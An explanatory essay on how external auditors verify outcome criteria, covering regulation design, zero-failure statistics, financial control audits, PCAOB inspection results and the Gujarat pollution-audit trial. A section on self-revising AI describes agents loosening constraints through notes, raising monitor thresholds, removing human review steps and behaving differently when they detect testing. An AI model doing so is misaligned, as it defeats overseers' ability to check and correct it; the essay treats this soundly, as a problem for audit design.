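# How external auditors verify that a system meets outcome criteria, from financial audit to AI that revises its own constraints

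## What it means to check a result instead of compliance with a rule

Many rules state a result and leave the method open. A company's accounts must give an accurate picture of its finances, a factory's emissions must stay under a limit, and an airliner must almost never suffer a catastrophic failure. An outcome criterion is a required result stated so that someone can judge whether a party has achieved it. An external auditor, a person or body outside the organisation, often makes that judgement by gathering evidence and reporting a conclusion that others rely on. Investors and passengers cannot inspect the accounts or the aircraft themselves. The auditor gives them assurance, or justified confidence in a claim, which comes in degrees and never amounts to certainty. Accountants have worked this way for well over a century, and nuclear, aviation and medical regulators have developed their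 own versions. AI companies and their critics now borrow from all of these fields to assess systems that may keep changing after the audit.

### Rules about means and rules about results

*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses car exhaust to distinguish two kinds of rule. An outcome-based rule, which regulators also call performance-based, might require all new cars to stay below a given level of emissions. A prescriptive rule might require every new car to carry a specific type of catalytic converter, a device that makes exhaust less toxic. To meet the emissions limit, a manufacturer can redesign the engine, fit a converter of its own choosing or drop petrol altogether, whereas the prescriptive rule requires it to fit the specified converter.

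The checker's job changes as well. An inspector can enforce the converter rule by looking under the car, but has to run the engine and measure the exhaust to enforce the emissions limit. The rule therefore needs a test procedure as well as a number. The choice of procedure matters a great deal because, in practice, any car that passes the test is treated as compliant.

Real rules fall along a scale between the two types. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. A rule may require the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or it may require the railway to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both versions let the railway choose its tools. An inspector needs only a tape measure to check the three-foot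 version, but could easily disagree with the railway about whether the plants are a fire hazard.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) points out that some professionals also use "performance-based" for rules that require a firm to run a safety management programme, in which it analyses its hazards, writes a plan, carries it out and reviews it. These management-based rules don't set a required level of safety. They prescribe actions, but for the whole organisation rather than for a single item such as a valve or a warning sign.

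It also matters where in the causal chain a criterion applies. Fitting a catalytic converter is an activity, the pollutant leaving the tailpipe is an output, and cleaner air and healthier lungs are the outcome the rule was written to achieve. Strictly speaking, then, an emissions limit is a criterion about an output, and it serves the outcome only to the extent that limiting emissions improves air quality and health. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulators sometimes understand that link poorly. Because people use "outcome criterion" for both outputs and outcomes, it helps to specify which one a particular criterion concerns.

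Organisations tend to measure their work rather than its results because the work is easier to measure, according to *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), a guide from the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending. Poor results can stay hidden for years. The full scale of payment protection insurance mis-selling in Britain became apparent only over time, and complaints were an imperfect gauge of current mis-selling because customers might be complaining about old sales. The guide recommends pairing indicators of what has already happened with others that give early warning.

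### Why regulators like outcomes, and when outcomes fail them

The argument for outcome-based rules is mostly economic. A firm knows its own operations better than a regulator does, so it can find the cheapest way to achieve the required result, and it can adopt a better method without a change in the law. A US court once remarked that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues answer that infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than lamps, and only a rule about visibility would allow the switch. Since a 1993 executive order, US presidents have told agencies to prefer outcome-based rules where feasible.

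Little systematic evidence supports this preference for outcome-based rules. Coglianese and colleagues searched the academic literature, asked the workshop's participants and wrote to an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of outcome-based rules with those of other rules. More than a decade later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the reasons for using outcome-based rules as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

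The workshop's main warning was about measurement. Outcome-based rules work well when someone can measure and verify actual performance, for example with a continuous monitor in a smokestack. Nobody can measure the meltdown rate of a reactor that has never melted down, so someone has to predict it, usually with a simulation. But a rare event has too many possible causes to simulate every combination. The modeller must also make assumptions about things that are hard to know, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models in its favour without anyone lying. Complicated models make this worse because fewer outsiders understand the analysis well enough to object.

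None of this is much of an argument for prescriptive rules. Several participants called such rules a "fig leaf" over the same uncertainty, and they had a point. A rule that specifies the sprinkler doesn't establish how likely people are to die in a fire, and it makes that question easier to avoid.

General-purpose AI also makes the condition harder to meet. A standard brake test works whether or not a car's brakes contain AI, but people use one language model for coding, research, drafting and much else, and no single test covers all of that. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) conclude that uniform performance tests are unrealistic for AI as a whole and recommend management-based rules. Under such rules, an auditor checks how a company looks for and handles risks, but a company can do both diligently and still misjudge those risks.

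### Three kinds of evidence

An auditor can check whether a result holds by measuring it. Measurement gives the most direct evidence, and it suits cases where the result is visible and failures are common enough to count. Its reliability still depends on who takes the measurement and whether conditions at the time resemble ordinary ones.

When the result is hidden or failures are rare, the auditor can test the controls, which are the procedures and mechanisms that should prevent a bad outcome or detect it in time. For example, if a company requires two signatures on every large payment, the auditor checks a sample of those payments for both signatures. Such controls operate every day, so they produce plenty of evidence even in a company that has never had a fraud. But a control can work perfectly and still have nothing to do with the failure that eventually occurs.

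The auditor's remaining option is to judge an argument or a model that predicts the result. In several industries the operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The auditor questions its assumptions, reworks the calculations and looks for scenarios the operator left out. This is the only kind of evidence that can cover events that have never happened, but it is also the kind with which people can most easily fool themselves.

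Most serious audits combine several kinds of evidence. To check that everyone can leave a building in time, a fire officer can time a drill, test the alarms and doors, and review an engineer's simulation of the smoke. The drill measures an evacuation without smoke or panic, so the officer needs the simulation to relate the result to a real fire.

### Who does the checking

People use "auditor", "certifier", "regulator" and "inspector" almost interchangeably, although these roles carry different powers. An auditor reports a conclusion and usually cannot stop anything. A certifier compares a product or an organisation with a published standard and issues a certificate, which customers or the law may require. A licensing authority is a public body that grants or refuses permission to operate before the activity begins. An inspector examines a particular site or device, usually on behalf of the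 state and often with power to order repairs or start proceedings. One body can have several of these roles. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design, for instance, its certificate works much like a licence. The burden of proof also differs between roles. An applicant for a licence has to show that a plant is safe, whereas an inspector who wants to close a running plant generally has to show that it is unsafe.

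An auditor is independent if they do not suffer for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. This depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and who can edit the report. The National Audit Office is highly independent. It certifies the accounts of government departments but reports to Parliament, and its head has statutory authority to examine how departments use their money. Commercial auditors typically take their fee from the company they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, discusses the risks of this "auditee pays" model in an appendix.

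An auditor needs access as well as independence, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. Access covers which documents, systems and staff the auditor can reach, how soon, and whether the auditor or the company picks the samples. An independent auditor without access can do little more than repeat the company's account of itself, while the company's own engineers have ample access but aren't independent.

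### How much a clean record proves

Auditors who measure rare failures often see none. Some simple mathematics shows what they can conclude from that. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect another. The chance of success on a single trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is small, a clean run would be a surprising thing to see from a system with failure rate p. The usual convention puts the line at 5%. An auditor excludes the rate p at 95% confidence when

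(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the minimum n is roughly 3/p. For a 5% failure rate, the exact calculation gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 trials. With 58 trials, 0.95^58 is 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit, while 0.95^59 is 0.048.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean trials at the chosen confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. That confidence level means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would pass all n trials at most one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% chance that this particular system is safe.

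| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million | about 3 million |

The same numbers appear in fields that otherwise have little in common. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut 3/n to surgeons who reported no complications from keyhole operations. Nuclear engineers run a safety simulation 59 times with varied inputs and take the worst result, because the chance that all 59 runs fall below the true 95th percentile is under 5% (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*). *CORE-RL* (2026), on AI control policies that learn by trial and error, gives 45 clean episodes for a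 5% rate at 90% confidence.

Even with no failures, a small sample can't rule out a substantial failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a method for evaluating AI systems raised no false alarms on 20 components, but the upper bound on its false alarm rate was still 13.9%. To exclude a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence, an auditor needs 59 trials if none fail and 93 if one does.

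The three million independent trials in the bottom row of the table are out of reach for most systems that people worry about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this limit as a theorem about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a budget caps the number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a test that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The harm rate itself depends on the scoring, since a stricter judge counts more borderline answers as harmful.

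The assumption most likely to fail is that test results are independent. An AI model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and choose one way of behaving for the whole test. A thousand prompts then provide no more information than that one choice reveals. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and that a certified limit can change substantially when those assumptions change.

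### Systems that change after the check

One such assumption, which is easy to miss, is that all the trials and the later use involve the same system. This can be false even for buildings. Coglianese and colleagues mention fire-suppression equipment that looked safe for a building's original use, before the building deteriorated or its owners put it to another purpose. AI systems can change much faster, and some can change themselves.

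A constraint is anything that limits what an AI system may do. The most accessible constraints are written in ordinary language. Many AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes between sessions and load a file of instructions at the start of each one. An agent told to ask before deleting files might write a note that its user dislikes interruptions, and then ask less often. This loosens the constraint, perhaps without changing the original instruction. A person can read and remove the note, but its effect on later behaviour is harder to judge.

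An agent that can edit its own configuration might give itself access to another folder or raise the threshold at which a monitor alerts a human. If it can edit the program that connects the model to its tools, it might remove the step that sends risky actions for review. Engineers can compare the old and new versions line by line if they have a record the agent cannot alter.

The deepest layer is the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to everything else. An agent with enough access could start another round of training on examples it selected. People cannot read the resulting change as they would read an edited instruction, so they have to test the model's behaviour again. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) ranks such layers by how easily people can see and reverse a change, and places the weights among the hardest.

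Developers also change all these things constantly. But a developer's update normally has a date, a version number and someone who decided to release it. Change control, the set of rules for which changes to an approved system need a new check and who does it, can apply to that decision. A self-revising system, one that can alter some of its own constraints after the check, may change in the middle of a task without a release, and two copies that started out identical may change differently. In intermediate arrangements, the system proposes a revision and a person approves it. How far those differ from self-revision depends on whether the person reads the proposals.

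An auditor's conclusion may be sound but apply to a version of the system that no longer exists. Suppose an agent passes 59 trials without a failure but rewrites one of its instructions after the 29th. Only the last 30 trials test the current version, and they give a 95% confidence upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate, compared with 5% for all 59. If the agent makes the change after the 59th trial instead, no trial has tested the current version, and the auditor needs a separate reason to think the old results still apply.

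## Financial audit: testing a company's controls and inspecting its auditors

Financial auditors face this problem every year, because a company hires new staff, replaces software and rewrites its procedures between audits, and last year's test results may no longer describe it. American auditors handle this under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. The standard covers an audit that ends in two opinions, one on the financial statements and one on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that should keep errors and fraud out of those statements. The two opinions can differ, because a company with poor controls may still produce accurate accounts.

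### What counts as a failure

Both opinions depend on materiality. An error is material if it is large or important enough to influence a reasonable investor. A $1 million mistake may be material for a small manufacturer but trivial for an oil company. Therefore, neither opinion guarantees that the accounts are free of errors.

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. An auditor who finds even one must issue an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts contain no misstatement. The auditor may judge what is "reasonably possible" without putting a number on it. This allows auditors to apply the criterion where nobody could calculate a probability, but it also means that two competent auditors can disagree.

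AS 2201 limits what auditors may claim. They only have to plan their work to find material weaknesses, so they must not report that there were no lesser deficiencies. If the company restricts their work, they must withdraw or state that no opinion is possible.

### From the accounts down to a single control

A large company has far more controls than anyone could test, so the auditor chooses among them from the top down, starting with the financial statements and identifying which accounts could contain a material misstatement, and of what kind. Auditors classify possible misstatements by assertion, meaning a claim that the accounts implicitly make. For example, a figure for warehouse stock implies that the stock exists, the list is complete, the valuation is right, the company owns the goods and the statements present them properly. The auditor may worry most about existence for cash and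 about completeness for debts, since a company that wants to look healthy might leave debts out.

For each risky assertion, the auditor asks what could go wrong and picks controls to test that would stop it. The auditor doesn't need to test two controls that do the same job, or one whose failure could not lead to a material misstatement. Some controls cover the whole company, such as the board's oversight of financial reporting and the procedure for closing the books. The auditor must pay particular attention to these because an executive who can order a subordinate to make a false entry can defeat most lower-level controls. The standard states that collusion and management override can get around internal control altogether.

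Auditors usually do a walkthrough to find out where the controls are. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people at each important step. The questions should go beyond that one transaction. For example, an auditor following a normal invoice should also ask what happens when an invoice is urgent or the usual approver is on holiday.

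The auditor then tests the control's design and its operation separately. The design test checks whether the control would prevent or detect a material misstatement if competent people carried it out as written, and the operation test checks whether competent people actually carry it out that way. The standard ranks the evidence for operation from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means repeating its work and comparing the result. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls, and generally needs more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it doesn't.

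External auditors may use tests done by the company's internal auditors, depending on how competent and objective the internal auditors are. High competence does not make up for low objectivity, or the reverse. As the risk associated with a control rises, the external auditors have to do more of the testing themselves.

### A payment control, tested on a sample

Suppose a company makes 4,000 payments above $50,000 in a year. A second manager must approve each one after comparing the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery note. The auditor wants to verify the assertion of occurrence, which means that each recorded cost comes from a real purchase.

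The auditor looks at the design first. If the second manager can also add new suppliers to the system, that manager could start a fraud without a dishonest first manager, and the second approval may protect very little. Suppose the payment software separates these powers and the design passes.

The auditor then asks the manager about the control, a step called inquiry, and she explains that she checks every invoice. The auditor watches her do this for a morning, but she may work differently when no one is watching. Records of past payments show that she clicked the approval button for each one, but not whether she compared the documents first. So the auditor takes a sample of payments and compares the invoice, order and delivery note for each. If the documents for a payment she approved don't match, the control failed.

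AS 2201 sets no sample sizes. By the zero-failure bound, 59 randomly chosen payments with no failures rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence, while 25 rule out only rates above about 11%. The bound's assumptions are more realistic here than in most of its uses. The payments are in the past, so nobody can behave differently because the auditor picked them, and random selection keeps the bound valid even if all the failures fell in one fortnight. The bound also requires that the company cannot alter the records after it learns which payments the auditor wants.

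Still, 5% of 4,000 payments is 200, or $30 million if the average payment is $150,000. If the auditor has set materiality at $12 million, the clean sample of 59 has not ruled out a level of failure that could matter. That threshold equals 80 average payments, or 2% of the total, and ruling out a 2% failure rate takes a clean sample of 149.

Most payments that skip a check are genuine, however, so $30 million in unchecked spending would not mean $30 million in false spending. This is one reason auditors also check the figures directly, for example by asking suppliers to confirm what they received. The standard requires these checks, called substantive procedures, for every relevant assertion, however good the controls look, but auditors can do fewer of them when controls are good.

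Suppose one of the 59 payments fails the test. A control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 7.8%, and the auditor has to find out what happened. A lapse on a day when the manager was ill is less worrying than software that lets anything marked "urgent" through without a second approval. Whether the urgent route is a material weakness depends on how much money could pass through it and what else might catch a false payment. For example, a monthly comparison of spending with the budget by the finance director would compensate for the gap only if it were precise enough to reveal a $12 million error.

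### Clean accounts and working controls

Paragraph B9 of AS 2201 requires the auditor to test the approval control itself, even after checking the figures directly and finding no false payments, because finding no misstatements does not establish that the control is effective.

A year without a material false payment is weak evidence that a company's control works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company without a working control has a 10% chance of such a payment each year, and that a working control stops them all. A clean year is then certain with the control and 90% likely without it. An auditor who starts out 50% confident that the control works should be about 53% confident after one clean year, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45) is about 0.53. Ten clean years in a row would raise that to only 74%, even if nothing else about the company had changed. Testing the control directly gives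 much stronger evidence. If staff skipped it on one payment in ten, an auditor who checked 59 payments would have a 0.2% chance of finding that it had been applied to all of them.

A misstatement is much stronger evidence that a company's controls are failing than clean figures are that they work. If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the controls would have missed, the standard treats that as an indicator of a material weakness. Under B9, a clean set of figures should still inform the auditor's view of the risk and hence the amount of testing. But it cannot replace testing the controls, just as a clean record cannot replace testing any safeguard that rarely has anything to stop.

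### An opinion as of a date

The auditor's opinion on controls applies as of a specific date, normally the last day of the financial year. The auditor must warn readers in the report that controls may later become inadequate as conditions change or staff stop following the procedures. The auditor still needs evidence from a period longer than that one day, though it may not have to cover the full year.

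This gives a company time to repair a broken control. If it replaces the manager's approval with an automatic match in October, paragraph .53 lets the auditor test only the new control for the year-end opinion on controls, provided it has run long enough to test. A control that runs many times a day produces enough evidence within weeks, but one that runs at the end of each quarter would have run only once by the end of December. The opinion on the financial statements covers the whole year, so an auditor who wants to rely on the old approval to do less checking of payments from January to September must test the old control too.

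Auditors cannot test everything at year-end, so they often test controls earlier and then do additional work to extend the results to year-end. Under paragraphs .55 and .56, the amount of additional work depends on the control's risk, the strength of the earlier evidence, the time left until year-end and the possibility of significant changes since the test. When the risk is low, asking staff whether anything has changed may be enough. This is a weakness, since the auditor may depend on the company to notice and report its own changes.

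Under paragraph .61, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. If staff knew that the auditor always sampled October, they could follow the controls carefully only in that month. Auditors might test in a different month, change the number of tests or combine the methods differently.

Paragraphs B28 and B29 allow a strategy called benchmarking for automated controls, which don't fail through human fatigue or absence. If a test shows that a program blocks payments without a matching order, it should keep blocking them as long as the program is unchanged. The auditor may therefore rely on last year's test if two conditions hold. First, the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that this particular control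 has not changed since the last test. The auditor's work thus shifts from testing the program to checking the people and records that govern changes to it.

An automated control can fail even if its code has not changed. A program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, and an error in the table makes the result wrong. The standard also gives the example of a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts. The control stops being effective once staff begin to post negative amounts. The auditor therefore has to repeat the original test after a period that depends on the circumstances.

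In financial audit, benchmarking provides the clearest reason to trust an old test result, and it assumes that someone other than the program decides when the program changes. An AI system that can edit its own instructions does not meet this condition unless a mechanism it cannot alter controls and records the edits. Auditors would also need to check the system's memory, much as they would check the table of rates.

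### Enron and the inspection of auditors

All of this relies on the auditor doing the work properly, but a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Researchers have tested this arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The danger of this arrangement became notorious with Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after keeping large debts off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and also sold Enron consulting services worth millions of dollars a year. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its audit business.

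Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act required managers of public companies to assess their internal controls and, at larger companies, required the auditor to give an independent opinion on them. It also created the PCAOB to inspect auditors, who had until then mostly reviewed one another. According to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, the board every year inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients, of which there are six. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years and must publish a report on each inspection.

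Audit firms do not choose their inspector, the PCAOB, or provide most of its funding. According to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), more than 8,400 public companies pay the fees that fund it. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so the PCAOB's independence depends partly on the government in office.

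### What the inspectors found

The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. Part I.A of an inspection report lists the audits in which, according to the inspectors, the firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) collects the rates from the reports the board published on 13 August 2026. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, whose clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

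| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits reviewed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes the kinds of deficiencies behind such a rate. Three of Deloitte's 64 audits had Part I.A deficiencies. In one, the auditors tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record revenue in some of its units. They still relied on those controls when deciding how many sales to check directly, so they checked too few. In another, Deloitte tested automated controls that used contracts' effective dates, but tested no controls over whether those dates were accurate. The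 same problem arose with the interest program and its table of rates.

A finding concerns the auditor's evidence, and the accounts may still be right. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of the 312 audits that the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The Center, which speaks for the audit profession, offers this figure as reassurance. The figure is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors without access to the books will miss some errors, so a low count of restatements does not show that the other accounts were free of errors.

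The rates do not describe a firm's audits as a whole either. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected, 48 were picked because they looked risky, 12 were picked at random, and four were picked by a team working on special topics. Inspectors reviewed only part of each audit. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. The 12 random ones had no Part I.A findings, but by the zero-failure bound, that result is still compatible with a deficiency rate as high as 22%. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between firms or over time.

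Christina Ho, a former member of the PCAOB's board, makes a more basic criticism in an article that Gibson Dunn summarise. She argues that inspectors focus too much on whether auditors documented their procedures and too little on whether audits catch serious problems. She points out that deficiency rates had risen even as restatements fell considerably over the past decade. If she is right that deficiency rates have little to do with the accuracy of accounts, their recent fall is weak evidence that accounts have improved. But restatements would also fall if auditors had become less willing to admit past errors, so the drop in restatements alone doesn't show that she is right.

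### Better audits or a weaker inspector

The firms attribute the fall to better work. EY's share of deficient audits dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm called a direct result of investing $1 billion in technology and staff. The improvement began before 2025 and extended to BDO and Grant Thornton. Ho and Flook add that preliminary findings had already pointed to further improvement during 2025, before the PCAOB's new chairman took office in February 2026.

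Kramer doubts that better audits explain the whole fall. He calculates that the Big Four's combined rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued, about twice the actual 8%. He puts the odds of a fall as large as EY's arising by chance at 1 in 6,000, and at 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the calculation assumes random sampling and inspectors choose most audits by risk. The odds cannot distinguish better auditing from more lenient inspection, because either would lower the rate.

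His suspicion therefore rests on events at the regulator. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) puts the 2026 budget at $362.1 million, down 9.4%. Enforcement also slowed. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) describes her departure as forced.

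The dates on the reports also struck Kramer as odd. A year earlier, all four Big Four reports had the same date in February. In 2026, the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. An audit firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board, which can remove any finding. After that, the firm can ask the SEC to review what remains. Kramer thinks the delays may reflect such disputes, more likely with the board than at the SEC, since an SEC review would normally have left a redacted report on the PCAOB's website. He concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. He also notes that the board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and asks whether they recused themselves from decisions about its report.

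In *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding told accounting firms, its potential clients, that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings successfully. It quoted the SEC's chief accountant, who hoped that a fresh look at inspections could avoid unnecessary findings. It also suggested that accounting firms ask the SEC to order the removal of any sign that a finding had been deleted from a report. If the SEC agreed, readers of a clean report could no longer tell whether the inspectors had found nothing or had been overruled. The advice appeared a week after the date on EY's report, so it cannot have caused the fall in the 2025 rates.

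Results from abroad are loosely consistent with Kramer's doubts. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026) reports on a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, who all inspect members of the same six international networks. The share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 34% to 35%. It was as low as 26% in 2022. If new technology had transformed auditing everywhere, the share should have fallen. But the American firms may have invested earlier or more than their foreign partners, and regulators differ in how they choose audits and what they count as a finding.

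Kramer complained that the PCAOB, unlike the year before, had published no study to explain the improvement. Its staff did publish a report on the 2025 inspections in October 2026. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the staff found continued improvement across a broad range of firms. But a staff report cannot settle a dispute about how strict the same staff and board are. It would be more useful to compare the draft findings with the published ones, or to have one team apply the same criteria to random samples of audits from both years, but neither comparison is public. The earlier improvement makes it plausible that audits did get better, but the published rates cannot show how much of the sudden drop in 2025 was due to changes in the audits and how much to changes in the inspections.

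Future rates may be even harder to compare with past ones. A new standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 for the systems that audit firms use to control the quality of their own work. The SEC approved amendments to it in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB's draft strategic plan would focus inspections on those systems, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026). Christina Ho also proposes this shift. It is attractive because a sound system should improve every audit a firm carries out, and inspectors can read only a few. But it would put inspectors one step further from the accounts, since they would be checking how a firm supervises the people who test a company's controls. They would still need to examine individual audits to find out whether that supervision works.

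## Pollution tests: the Gujarat auditor trial and the Volkswagen diesels

PCAOB inspectors cannot redo an audit, but a second team can check a pollution reading by returning to the same chimney a few days later and measuring the same gas. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and found that auditors had been inventing readings. Laboratories testing Volkswagen's diesel cars measured the right gas honestly and with good instruments, but their readings were misleading because the cars ran differently during the test than on the road.

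### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily, on top of the state's own inspections. Most plants of the kind researchers later studied hired and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured chimney emissions and wastewater, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

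As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificate to be withdrawn over a false report. But the prices plants paid suggested that many auditors were not doing proper audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator distrusted the reports and rarely acted on them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them.

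### A trial with 473 plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

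Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors there. Auditors had reported particle emissions from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the colleges found them above it at 59%. Auditors had reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted to save the cost of measuring could write down a number slightly below the limit, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

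Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the repeat readings. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point rate of false compliance by 80%, to about 5%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Preparation by the plants cannot explain most of the false reports. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have burned less fuel or switched on its filters for the day, making even an honest auditor's reading lower than an unannounced repeat. But plants in the new system also knew when the auditor was coming, and the gap between the two readings was far smaller there. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement either, because some firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher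 pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new system.

### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants from both groups. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

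A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to keep the uncapped figure, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also very high. Still, the evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful.

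The share of readings within the limits was 57% in the ordinary system and less than three percentage points higher in the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties help explain why it changed so little. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Once auditors reported truthfully, the dirtiest plants were most at risk of being penalized, and they could cut their pollution a great deal without reaching the limit. Counting only compliant plants would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

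### Why the trial cannot separate the parts

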